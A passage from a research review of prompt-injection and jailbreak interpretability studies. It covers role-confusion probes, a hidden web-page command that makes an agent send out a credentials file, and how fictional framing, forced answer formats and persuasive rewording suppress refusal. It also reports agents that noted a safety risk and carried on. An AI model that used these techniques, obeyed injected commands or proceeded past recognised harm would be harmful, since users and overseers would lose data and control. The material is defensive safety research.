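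A model's behaviour can't easily confirm or refute this view. Ye and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, distinguish two ways a model can resist an injected instruction. It can recognise that the text came from a tool and has no authority, which protects it however the attacker words the command. Or it can recognise a familiar attack, which protects it only until someone finds an unfamiliar wording. They suspect that current models mostly do the second, because human testers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against late-2025 models that did almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks. But a low attack success rate alone doesn't show which kind of resistance a model has. A high rate doesn't show why the model failed, since a model that obeys a web page may have mistaken its source, or identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway.

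### How the role probes work

Ye and colleagues looked for the mistake inside the network with their role probes, which they had trained on the same web text wrapped in each of the five role tags. They used 250 passages per model, each 1,024 tokens long.

In some models, the assistant's answer has to follow a block of reasoning, so it comes later in the sequence than text in the other roles. To control for position, the researchers added random filler before the text in the other roles. They also left out the activations of the tags, so the probe had to detect a tag's effect on the words inside it.

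The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, which turns an activation vector h into a probability for each role r:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

Training sets the weights w and the constants b, and the sum runs over all roles s. A token's Userness is its probability for "user". Toolness, Systemness and Assistantness are defined the same way, and CoTness is the probability that the token belongs to the model's chain of thought.

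Suppose the exponents for a token are 3 for user, 1 for tool and 0 for each of the other three roles. Userness is then e³ / (e³ + e¹ + 3), or about 78%, and Toolness is about 11%. If a tool tag added 2 to the tool exponent, Toolness would only equal Userness, at about 47% each. Because the probabilities always sum to one, Userness can be high even when "user" fits poorly, as long as the other roles fit worse.

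Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it correctly identified both the tags on new passages of neutral text and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. The second check is sensible, but it could favour probes that respond to style, because the style matches the tag in a real conversation.

### When style and tag disagree

The researchers first tried the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using a short conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, where its Userness was only 2%. Since the probes had learned only how tags affect the activations on neutral text, this suggests that style and tags change the activations in overlapping ways, and that style has the larger effect.

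They then ran 200 conversations, with messages written by real users, through four models. The table shows the percentage scores for the users' messages in their correct tags and inside tool tags.

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
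| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

If tags determined the role, Userness would fall to about zero inside tool tags. The tags had some effect, since Qwen's Toolness rose from 4.1% to 19.5%, but style clearly had more. The tags had even less effect on the models' own answers, whose Assistantness stayed at 85 to 98% inside tool tags.

The probes were trained on web text, and a linear classifier can give confident but meaningless scores on unfamiliar input such as conversations. This probably doesn't fully explain the results, because meaningless scores wouldn't keep matching the original roles after the researchers removed the tags.

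For system text, the main cue was position. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context had a Systemness of nearly 100%. The model's real system prompt, with its proper tags, scored only about 5% when the researchers moved it to token 100. They tested this on one model, and training on system prompts varies a lot between models.

### Role scores and injection success

The main test of injected instructions used gpt-oss-20b as an agent whose workspace held a file of simulated credentials. The user asked for a summary of a web page in which the researchers had hidden a command to send the file to an outside server. They kept the command the same and tested 212 variants of the text around it, which differed in formatting and in whether they attributed the command to a user, an assistant or a tool.

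Ye and colleagues then measured the Userness of the command's tokens alone, before the model had written any of its response to the page. Variants that named the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by Userness. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the lowest-Userness group and 70% of the time in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

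Perhaps variants that name the user are simply better attacks, and Userness only reflects which variant was used. To check, the researchers fitted a regression that included both:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the variant names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds. For a variant that names a tool, the formula gives a success rate of about 10% at a Userness of 0.1 and 40% at 0.4. For one that names the user, the rates are 33% and 75%. Userness therefore predicts success even among variants that claim the same source. The claimed source also has some effect when Userness is held fixed, possibly because the probe measures perceived role imperfectly or because the claim affects compliance in some other way.

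In a separate test using text that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

Role scores also had some predictive value when nobody was attacking the model. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether the model followed the user's instruction, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for token count. The result is modest, but known attack patterns can't explain it.

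### Whether the score tracks the cause

The success rates show that Userness and compliance rise together, but something else could cause both. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), raised this possibility after repeating parts of the study on the same model with 16 harmful prompts. He compares the probe to a thermometer, which can be used to identify a sick patient, although cooling the thermometer would not make the patient well.

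He reproduced the direction of the main results for imitated reasoning, but two findings made him doubt the causal claim. CoTness no longer predicted success well when he compared only texts written in the same style. About 95% of the difference in activations between the original and reworded texts also lay outside the directions that the role probe uses. This second finding is weaker than it sounds, because rewording changes many things besides a text's apparent role, so most of the difference would lie outside those directions anyway. His attempts to change the role signal directly were inconclusive.

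One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the probe's direction is probably a downstream reading of the model's perception of role, not the cause itself. He argued that the fixed-command experiment still supports the causal claim. A correlation between Userness and success could arise in three ways: confusion causes success, success causes confusion, or something else causes both. Success can't cause confusion, because Userness is measured first. A common cause would have to respond to both real role tags and plain statements about who is speaking, and also influence compliance. In his view, anything that does all three is either role perception or a part of it.

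The argument resembles the instrumental-variable method in economics, as the author says, and likewise assumes that the surrounding text affects compliance only by changing the perceived role. That assumption may not hold, because the claimed source has a separate effect in the regression, although an imperfect probe would produce the same result. The author also concedes that the case is weaker for imitated reasoning, where rewording changes many things at once. I find the evidence for user-like commands fairly persuasive, but it comes from one command and one 20-billion-parameter model.

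### Earlier ways of detecting a change of task

Two earlier methods detect signs that a document has taken control of a model, but they don't measure what role the model assigned to the document. TaskTracker, by Abdelnabi and colleagues, compares a model's activations before and after it reads external text, and uses the difference to detect a change of task. Attention Tracker, by Hung and colleagues (2025), identifies attention heads whose attention moves from the user's original instruction to the injected one, a shift called the "distraction effect". It gives a higher attack score when those heads attend less to the original instruction.

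Later methods mostly use other signals. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared Attention Tracker with four of them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. PIShield is a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. A probe by Dong and colleagues detects whether an agent has just been exposed to an injection. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates activations into words the model might be about to use, and Gupta and Tembey used it to look for words related to attacks. They also adapted the role probes to measure the Systemness of the external text instead of its Userness.

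Each model received 2,000 injections, and an automated judge decided whether it had followed each one. Qwen followed 800 and Gemma 569. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating each group of injections, those followed and those not followed, from the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
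| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe (Systemness) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Dong exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker, the role probe and the exposure probe did better on injections that the models followed, while PIShield and the J-lens did better on injections that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to recognise and therefore to reject, while a subtler one may influence the answer without standing out.

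The role result agrees with Ye and colleagues' theory but is only a loose test of it. The user's task and the external text were both in the user's turn, so the experiment never tested text that was tagged as tool output but written like a user. The successful and unsuccessful injections also differed in wording, length and source. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks had been modified with an extra directive presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. A method that responds to such wording would appear to predict success. This can't explain much of the result for Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks were modified.

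Attention Tracker's high scores are less informative about the mechanism than they seem. A model can't follow an instruction without using information from it, so we should expect some extra attention to the injected text whatever made the model obey. Role confusion could draw that attention if some heads respond more strongly to text that resembles a user's request. Gupta and Tembey scored each method separately, so their results can't show whether one signal leads to the other.

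Recognising an injection also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a result from Dong and colleagues on 634 turns that contained an injection and that the exposure probe had flagged. In 47% of them, Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A mistake about who is speaking may therefore be only part of the problem.

### Documents that contain no command

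Role confusion can explain why a model follows injected instructions, because many of them would be acceptable if they came from the user. A user may reasonably ask an agent to upload their own file, and the same request is dangerous only because it comes from a web page. A model that mistakes the page's text for the user's may therefore comply as it would with a real user request.

A harmful question with documents is different because the request does come from the user, and the model refuses it when there are no documents. Even if the model gave a Wikipedia paragraph the same authority as the user, the paragraph would add no authority that the question didn't already have.

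An ordinary paragraph is also unlikely to acquire that authority. To be accepted, a probe had to identify the tags correctly on neutral web text, which resembles an encyclopedia paragraph much more than a user's message does. The model therefore probably represents such a paragraph as tool output when a tool returns it. A RAG template that pastes the paragraph into the user's turn does give it user tags, but the pages in Nawal and colleagues' experiments did slightly less harm when pasted into the prompt than when a tool fetched them. If authority explained the harm, the pasted pages should have done more, although the order of page and request also differed.

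The model more plausibly mistakes the retrieved text for its own words. Encyclopedia prose reads somewhat like a chatbot's explanations, and the models' answers kept a high Assistantness even inside tool tags. A model might treat a relevant passage as the start of its own answer and continue it. This could also explain why the article about bicycles had little effect, since it couldn't start an answer to an unrelated question. However, Ye and colleagues didn't test any documents without commands, and their results on neutral text count against this explanation.

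In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues propose a broader idea that would cover such documents. They argue that role perception is a matter of degree, so its effects on behaviour probably are too. Every token might then shift the model's state a little, even in ways that only the system prompt or the user should control. They call this "subconscious steering". In their example, the enthusiastic tone of a shopping page makes an agent more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend the product, even though the page contains no instruction to do so.

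The evidence for this idea is thin. The paper describes it as "speculative and not empirically validated". The write-up mentions some early testing in which text on a page could shift traits such as trust and scepticism, but gives no figures. It also mentions that text about cockroaches on the pages of food products failed to make agents less likely to buy them.

The steady rise in injection success with Userness can't fill this gap. Each attempt either succeeded or failed, and the curve averages over many attempts. It would look much the same if every attempt had a sharp threshold that varied with the page and the wording. An intermediate Userness is also ambiguous, because it averages over the command's tokens, some of which may score high and others low. Every page in the experiment contained a command, so the curve provides no evidence about text that influences a model without containing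 a command.

Nawal and colleagues' results also count against the version of the idea in which a document's tone carries over to the model. Pages that warned against an act made models more compliant, although if tone carried over, the warnings should have made them more cautious. Masking the dangerous subject made refusal openings common again, even though the warnings remained. If ordinary documents do shift a model's state by degrees, their subject seems to matter more than their tone.

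## The view that harm is recognised but refusal is suppressed

On a fourth view, the network still registers that a request is harmful when retrieved text is added, but this information no longer leads to a refusal. "Recognised" here means only that a researcher can read the request's harmfulness from the activations.

Testing this view requires a harmfulness signal that stays high when a model answers a harmful request and low when it refuses a harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a signal in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

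### Two signals at two positions

The researchers measured the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer. Both tokens can draw on the whole instruction, but the template seems to matter for refusal. When they deleted the template tokens after the instruction, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%. The other two models' rates fell from near 100% to 81% and 85%.

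At each position, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then gave every other activation h a score:

s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

A positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests. The model's mistakes, in which it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, make it possible to tell whether the score follows harmfulness or refusal. At the last token of the instruction, the score mostly matched whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, just before the answer, it mostly matched whether the model refused.

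Alarming vocabulary can't easily explain the result, because the wrongly refused requests came from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The researchers next computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3-8B refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction on the other two models.

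Both directions can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

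The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger evidence than the result for the refusal direction. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction could keep the answer at "No" by favouring that word, even if it also changed the model's judgement. The harmfulness direction normally makes refusals more likely, but here it produced an affirmative answer, which is hard to explain unless it affects how the model judges the instruction.

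### How often the signal survives

When a model answers a harmful request, the harmfulness signal is sometimes missing. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that averages s over all layers at the end of the instruction and labels a request harmful if the average is positive. The table shows how often the signal was still present, measured as the percentage of answered harmful requests that the detector labelled harmful. It covers plain requests and three kinds of deliberate attempt to bypass refusal.

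| Model | Plain request | Persuasive rewording | Added template | Added suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.9 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.6 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 100.0 |

Nearly all the plain harmful requests that Llama-2 answered still produced the harm signal, but more than 40% of those answered by the other two models did not. Some of those may have been borderline requests, and the researchers acknowledge that zero may not be the right cut-off. Still, the results don't support a general claim that the signal is present whenever a model wrongly answers a harmful request. Persuasive rewording often removed the signal itself, most of all in Llama-2.

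The signal was much more stable when the researchers changed the model instead of the prompt. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction hardly changed.

### Evidence from other models

The harmfulness and refusal signals also appear to be separate in GPT-OSS. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at a later token. Harmful and harmless requests were easy to distinguish, with averages about five standard deviations apart on the harmfulness measure. The low cosine is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, since the two directions were measured at different tokens and may differ for that reason alone.

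Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separated the signals in another way, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They switched off the attention heads that contribute most to refusal and trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the remaining activations. The result is their "recognition axis". They based an "execution axis" on a difference of differences:

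(harmful, heads on − harmful, heads off) − (harmless, heads on − harmless, heads off)

The second bracket removes effects unrelated to refusal that come from switching off the heads. In the later layers, the cosine between the two axes fell close to what random vectors would give. But the method assumes that switching off these heads removes refusal without affecting recognition, so some of the measured separation comes from this assumption.

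A steering test gives more direct evidence. The researchers took 100 prompts that could be read as harmful or harmless and pushed the models' activations along the recognition axis. Llama then interpreted 42% of the prompts as harmful, Mistral 74% and Qwen 96%. Llama refused only 9.5% of the prompts it interpreted as harmful, while Mistral and Qwen each refused about 93% of theirs.

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that changing recognition of harm doesn't trigger refusal holds only for Llama. In Mistral and Qwen, recognition led to refusal almost every time. This fits the fourth view reasonably well, since context can only break a link between harmfulness and refusal if the link normally works.

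Refusal may be more complex than either study suggests. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a harmfulness direction that could reliably restore refusal, but no separate refusal direction that could. The decision to refuse may therefore not be a single signal that context weakens.

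### Fictional framing

If the fourth view is right, a change of context should leave the harmfulness signal strong at the request but weaken refusal where the answer begins. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this with fictional framing. They took 920 harmful requests from two benchmarks, wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic and form, and placed both versions in four fictional settings. Depending on the model and benchmark, models refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests without a fictional setting and 0% to 10% with one, averaged over the four settings.

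The researchers subtracted the average activation for the harmless versions from the average for the harmful ones. With r for this contrast without the fictional setting and δ for the contrast with it, they computed

ρ = (δ·r) / |r|²

A ρ of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and a ρ of 0 means nothing remains along that direction. For requests that had lost their refusal, ρ in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request's own tokens, but 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens that introduce the answer.

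The view predicts this pattern. The score ρ is low at the start of the answer because the contrast both shrank and changed direction. ρ is the ratio of the contrasts' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In Gemma-2-9B, the contrast at that point had a quarter of its original length and a ρ of 0.114, which implies a cosine of roughly 0.46.

The models still refused some requests in the fictional setting, even though the contrast for these requests had shrunk by more than two-thirds. Their ρ at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30, higher than for the requests the models stopped refusing. Refusal may fail below some threshold, or the two groups may differ in some other way.

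The comparison also has a confound for the Llama and Qwen models, because their plain prompts included a short system message that the fictional versions lacked. Gemma showed the same pattern without this difference in its prompts, so the missing message can't be the whole explanation.

To test causation, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing contrast, r − δ, at the start of the answer. In the best settings, the models then refused every request in the group. Removing the original contrast from plain harmful prompts stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. However, the researchers computed these edits from the same requests they tested them on, and they describe the tests as exploratory.

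A related set of edits, tested on separate requests, moved the activations towards the average for prompts without one part of the fictional framing. When the prompt had no persona, these edits reduced harmful answers and increased refusals on average in all four models. But one edit also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The activations at the start of the answer clearly influence refusal, but an edit that makes Gemma refuse so many harmless requests hasn't repaired a link between harm and refusal.

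In a more targeted experiment on Llama, researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with the outputs those heads produced for the same request without the fictional scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 points, and replacing random heads had no comparable effect. The researchers don't claim that these heads carry the harmfulness signal to the answer. Their attempts to trace a path from the heads to later parts of the network didn't distinguish the heads from the controls.

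### A forced answer format

Restricting the form of the answer can also weaken refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the same questions about hazardous subjects in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The models sometimes refused the open-ended versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones.

Llama's activations had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction on open-ended questions that it usually refused. On multiple-choice versions of those questions, the cosine was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. Qwen showed the same pattern, but much more weakly.

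When the prompt already contained the answer options, adding an instruction to reply with a single letter reduced the probability of a typical first refusal token from about 0.5 to 0.05 in Llama, so the options were not the main cause of the drop in refusal. The instruction had the same effect in the system message as in the user's turn.

Epifantsev and colleagues also traced which tokens each layer favoured. In Llama's multiple-choice runs, the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18, while in open-ended runs, refusal built up more slowly from about layer 11. They propose that the quick choice of a letter prevents the slower refusal from forming.

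The causal test of this idea is weak. In Llama, removing the ten heads that most favoured answer letters reduced the correct letter's probability from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the refusal token's from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Because probabilities sum to one, the refusal token's probability may have risen only because the letter's fell. The control, removing random heads, can't rule this out because it barely changed the letter's probability. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

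The experiment measured refusal but not harmfulness, so it can't show that the model still represented the request as harmful. It does provide evidence that an instruction about how to answer can suppress refusal. In retrieval, an instruction to answer from documents, like the one in An and colleagues' prompts, may work the same way, by making some kind of answer likely before refusal has built up.

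### A reaffirmed statement

A model may also fail to refuse a message whose harmful meaning is intact. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) compared harmful claims written as direct statements, as questions, and as questions followed by an affirmation. An affirmed question endorses the claim as fully as a direct statement does. Across 108 matched sets, Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of the direct statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions.

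The projection onto the refusal direction also partly recovered. Turning the statement into a question lowered it in 99 of 105 additional samples, and the affirmation reversed 63% of the decrease.

The researchers then selected 13 cases in which the model refused only the direct statement. At layer 52, they added the difference between the direct statement's activations and the affirmed version's activations to those of the affirmed version, over the last 21 tokens. This restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases.

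That number is less impressive than it sounds, because adding the whole difference replaces the affirmed version's activations with those of a statement that the model is known to refuse. The edit shows that these activations can determine refusal, but not which part of them does.

Xu and colleagues therefore split the difference into two parts. The part aligned with the change from statement to question restored refusal in 11 cases, and the remainder restored it in none. When they removed the aligned part's projection onto the refusal direction at the last two tokens, it restored refusal in only one case. The incomplete recovery along the refusal direction does seem to matter in these 13 cases.

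The researchers also averaged the differences into a single correction and added it to new prompts. It restored refusal in 11 of 15 cases and caused 2 new refusals among 26 harmless prompts. The samples are small, but these results make it less likely that the effect depended only on copying each statement's own activations.

The evidence that the model still represented the claim as harmful is weaker. All 13 of its answers to the affirmed versions endorsed the claim, so the affirmation clearly affected how the model processed it. But endorsing a claim doesn't show that the model represented it as harmful, and the causal tests measured refusal but not a separate harmfulness signal.

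### How far this carries over to retrieval

No published study appears to have measured both the harmfulness and refusal signals on the same harmful questions with and without documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser varied the documents carefully but examined only the answers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies encoded prompts, explains that a drop in refusals can't show whether the harmfulness signal has weakened or the model no longer uses it. A weakened signal calls for better safety training data, while an unused one calls for a repair later in the model's processing. The researchers tried to distinguish the two with a probe built on other prompts but withdrew the result as defective. A study of retrieval could have the same problem if it used a probe trained on questions without documents.

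The closest evidence with web pages in the model's context is behavioural. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-using agents tasks in which information on the pages made the final step harmful. It also showed the same models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. When asked, models that reasoned first chose to stop on 90 to 97% of the harmful tasks, compared with 9 to 15% of the harmless versions. As agents, they carried out 18 to 51% of the harmful tasks. When asked about the harmful tasks they carried out, they chose to stop on 81 to 89%.

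Asking a model separately about safety may prompt a judgement that it doesn't make while working on a task. This doesn't easily explain why some agents mentioned a safety problem in their own reasoning and then went ahead. But the study doesn't show what the pages changed, because it didn't test the tasks without them. Models that didn't reason first were also much worse at the safety judgement, choosing to stop on 62 to 73% of harmful tasks and 38 to 44% of harmless ones.

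Measurements inside the network have a different problem when an agent fetches a page after the request. The page can't change the request's activations, so a harmfulness signal at the end of the request would be the same whatever the page contained. That signal would seem to confirm the fourth view even if the model had lost the information by the time it answered. Only measurements taken after the page could show whether the model still had that information.

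In ordinary RAG, the documents usually come before the question, so they can change the question's harmfulness signal. Encyclopedia paragraphs might make a dangerous question look more like research and so lower the signal, as persuasive rewording did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Harmful documents might raise the signal for a harmless question, which could explain the unnecessary refusals in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*.

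Fictional framing and forced answer formats both tell the model how to respond, so they resemble the instructions in a RAG prompt more than a retrieved document such as a Wikipedia paragraph. Chowdhury and colleagues found that parts of a prompt with little effect alone could have a large effect together, so a document and an instruction to use it might also weaken refusal more together than either would alone.

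The view also doesn't explain why the process fails, only where. Dilution could produce the same pattern as fictional framing, with the harmfulness signal intact at the request but too little of it reaching the start of the answer. A strong tendency to answer from relevant documents could also outweigh refusal. The fourth view needs a cause like these to explain why relevant pages weakened refusals in Nawal and colleagues' tests while an article about bicycles had little effect.

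Harmfulness is often the wrong signal to look for in injected instructions, because the command may be harmless apart from its source. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models distinguish a command they should follow from the same command given as data. Probes detected this distinction in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the researchers reversed the link between role and formatting in the probes' training data.

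The role distinction could be read from Qwen's activations, but editing the activations along the role direction left the attack success rate on simulated Slack tasks near its starting level of 34.6%. Editing along a direction computed from successful and failed attacks reduced the rate to 21.2%. A harmfulness signal could likewise be readable without being useful for stopping attacks.

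## Where in the network compliance is decided

A probe could detect the role signal that Yu and colleagues studied in *Readable Before Actionable*, but changing the signal had little effect on what the model did. Researchers look for signals that do affect the model by editing one layer at a time and recording which edits change its behaviour. Two studies from 2026 did this for prompt injection, and both found information that probes could detect well before the layers where edits worked.

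### Replacing the state at one layer

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the role of a customer-service assistant. The system prompt told the models to answer only questions about a fictional company's products and to politely decline everything else. The test queries included ordinary questions for comparison and attempts to talk the models out of this role, some disguised as stories or role-play. The researchers used keyword matching to sort the models' answers to these attempts into compliant and resistant, and a second language model checked the labels.

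For each layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over the runs in which the model had resisted. They then repeated the runs in which it had complied, replaced that token's vector at one layer, and let the model continue:

h ← μ

where h is the vector in the compliant run and μ is the resistant average for the same layer. The flip rate is the percentage of these runs in which the model then resisted.

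In Qwen3-4B, the main test model, the replacement had little effect through layer 18 of 36. The flip rate rose steeply from layer 19 and reached 91.7% at layer 24. It peaked at 85.5% in Qwen3-14B and 77.1% in Phi-3-mini. The replacement had little effect in the first 44% of any model's layers, and its effect peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through. Yet in Qwen3-4B, a probe distinguished attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer.

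Replacing a whole vector might simply disrupt the model, so the researchers tried other replacements. One test used prompts that the model obeyed in some samples and resisted in others, which rules out wording as the explanation. Without an edit, the probability of resisting was 0.57. Replacing the vector at layer 24 with the average from resistant runs raised it to 0.93, while the average from compliant runs left it almost unchanged at 0.54. A random vector of matching size lowered it to 0.15, perhaps because the damaged output no longer contained a recognisable refusal.

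The average from runs that resisted direct attacks also worked on disguised attacks, reversing 96.5% of compliant runs at layer 30. Part of this effect was not specific to resistance, because the average from ordinary questions reversed 42.1%.

### Why early edits can fail

Much of what probes detect in the first layer is probably just wording. A probe on Qwen3-4B's first layer separated attacks from ordinary questions perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but a first-layer detector scored 0.888 when the harmless questions used vocabulary similar to the attacks'. That detector also caught only 13.3% of attacks that replaced letters with similar-looking digits, while a detector at layer 24 caught all of them.

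Early edits may also fail regardless of what the network has computed by then, because Wen and colleagues changed only the last token's vector. After an edit at layer 10, the attack's own tokens still have their original vectors, and attention heads in the next layers can copy information from them back into the last token. Near the end of the network, few layers remain to undo the edit, and the last token's vector nearly determines the first word of the answer.

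A late peak is therefore partly a result of the method. The layer where the effect begins is more informative, because it suggests when the last token has received most of the relevant information. Early processing of the attack may still matter even though early edits fail. Testing that would require editing the attack's tokens in the early layers.

The researchers also checked whether layer 24 computes the decision itself. Replacing only the output of its attention heads reversed 21.4% of compliant runs, as did replacing only its feed-forward output. Replacing the whole vector reversed 90.5%. They conclude that the signal mostly arrives from earlier layers, and they call layer 24 a "leverage point" rather than the place where the model first computes the decision, which is a more modest claim than the paper's title suggests.

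Earlier research on facts supports that caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the older model GPT-J knew and used a form of activation patching to find the layers that carried each one. They then tried to overwrite the facts by editing the weights of different layers. At layer 6, a common choice for such edits, the patching effect correlated slightly negatively with the edit's success (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%. The best place to change a behaviour may therefore differ from the place where the network normally produces it.

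Another argument Wen and colleagues give for the importance of layer 24 is that attacks were easiest to detect there. The detector at that layer had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.892 at the last layer. But the bottleneck and the best layer for detection may not coincide in other models. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found that their probes for injected commands worked best at the second of 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B and the 18th of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B, both much too early to match a bottleneck in the final third.

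### How many directions carry the effect

Wen and colleagues next asked how much of the vector they needed to replace. They found the directions along which the activations of compliant and resistant runs varied most, and moved the compliant state towards the resistant average along only the first k of them. The flip rates, in per cent, were:

| Directions used | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
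|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 54.3 | 45.6 |
| 8 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 72.5 |
| 64 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 80.8 |
| All | 90.5 | 87.7 | 81.3 |

Eight directions out of 2,560 in the smallest model, or 5,120 in the others, recovered about 90% of the full effect. A single direction recovered 37% to 62%, so the mechanism seems to involve few directions, but more than one. In a slightly different version of the test, eight learned directions reversed 85.7% of compliant runs, while eight random directions, with the edit scaled to match, reversed 38.1%. Some of the effect therefore doesn't depend on finding the right directions.

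### Commands inside retrieved text

Those attacks arrived as user messages. To study injected instructions, Wen and colleagues wrote 600 prompts on 300 topics, with the command inside a simulated knowledge-base result. Qwen3-4B followed the command in 150 of them.

The method largely failed to reverse compliant runs. The average of the resistant runs reversed 28.7% of them at layer 24, and its highest rate was 43.3%, at the last layer. A random vector and the average of the compliant runs each reversed 43.3% at the last layer too, so this result gives no evidence of a signal specific to resisting.

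The researchers attribute this to the resistant average. With 300 topics in the set, they argue, an individual run differs from that average mostly because of its topic. They tested this explanation on a separate pilot set of 60 prompts that presented the retrieved text as support tickets. Qwen3-4B obeyed 44 of the prompts. The resistant average from the direct attacks reversed 95.5% of these 44 runs at layer 24, while the pilot's own resistant average, based on just 16 runs, reversed 15.9%. The 95.5% and 43.3% can't be compared directly because the prompts differ.

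The pilot makes the researchers' explanation plausible, and the low rate for the pilot's own average suggests that an arbitrary replacement would not have worked. However, they report no random-vector control for the pilot. They also describe the new outputs as coherent refusals, but a model that correctly handles an injected instruction should ignore it and still answer the customer. The transplanted average came from runs in which the model declined a user's request, so it may have made the model decline in general without restoring any distinction between commands and data.

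This sensitivity to the set-up is a known problem. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that changing the metric or the method of corrupting the input could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

The effect also shrank on more varied attacks. On direct injections from two public datasets, replacing the state at layer 24 reversed 12.2% of compliant runs, compared with 1.1% for a random vector. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, the peak reversal rate was 21%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token, the peak was 6%, compared with 4% for a random vector. I wouldn't assume that current reasoning models have a single late bottleneck, since their compliance may develop over many generated tokens.

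### Patching one component

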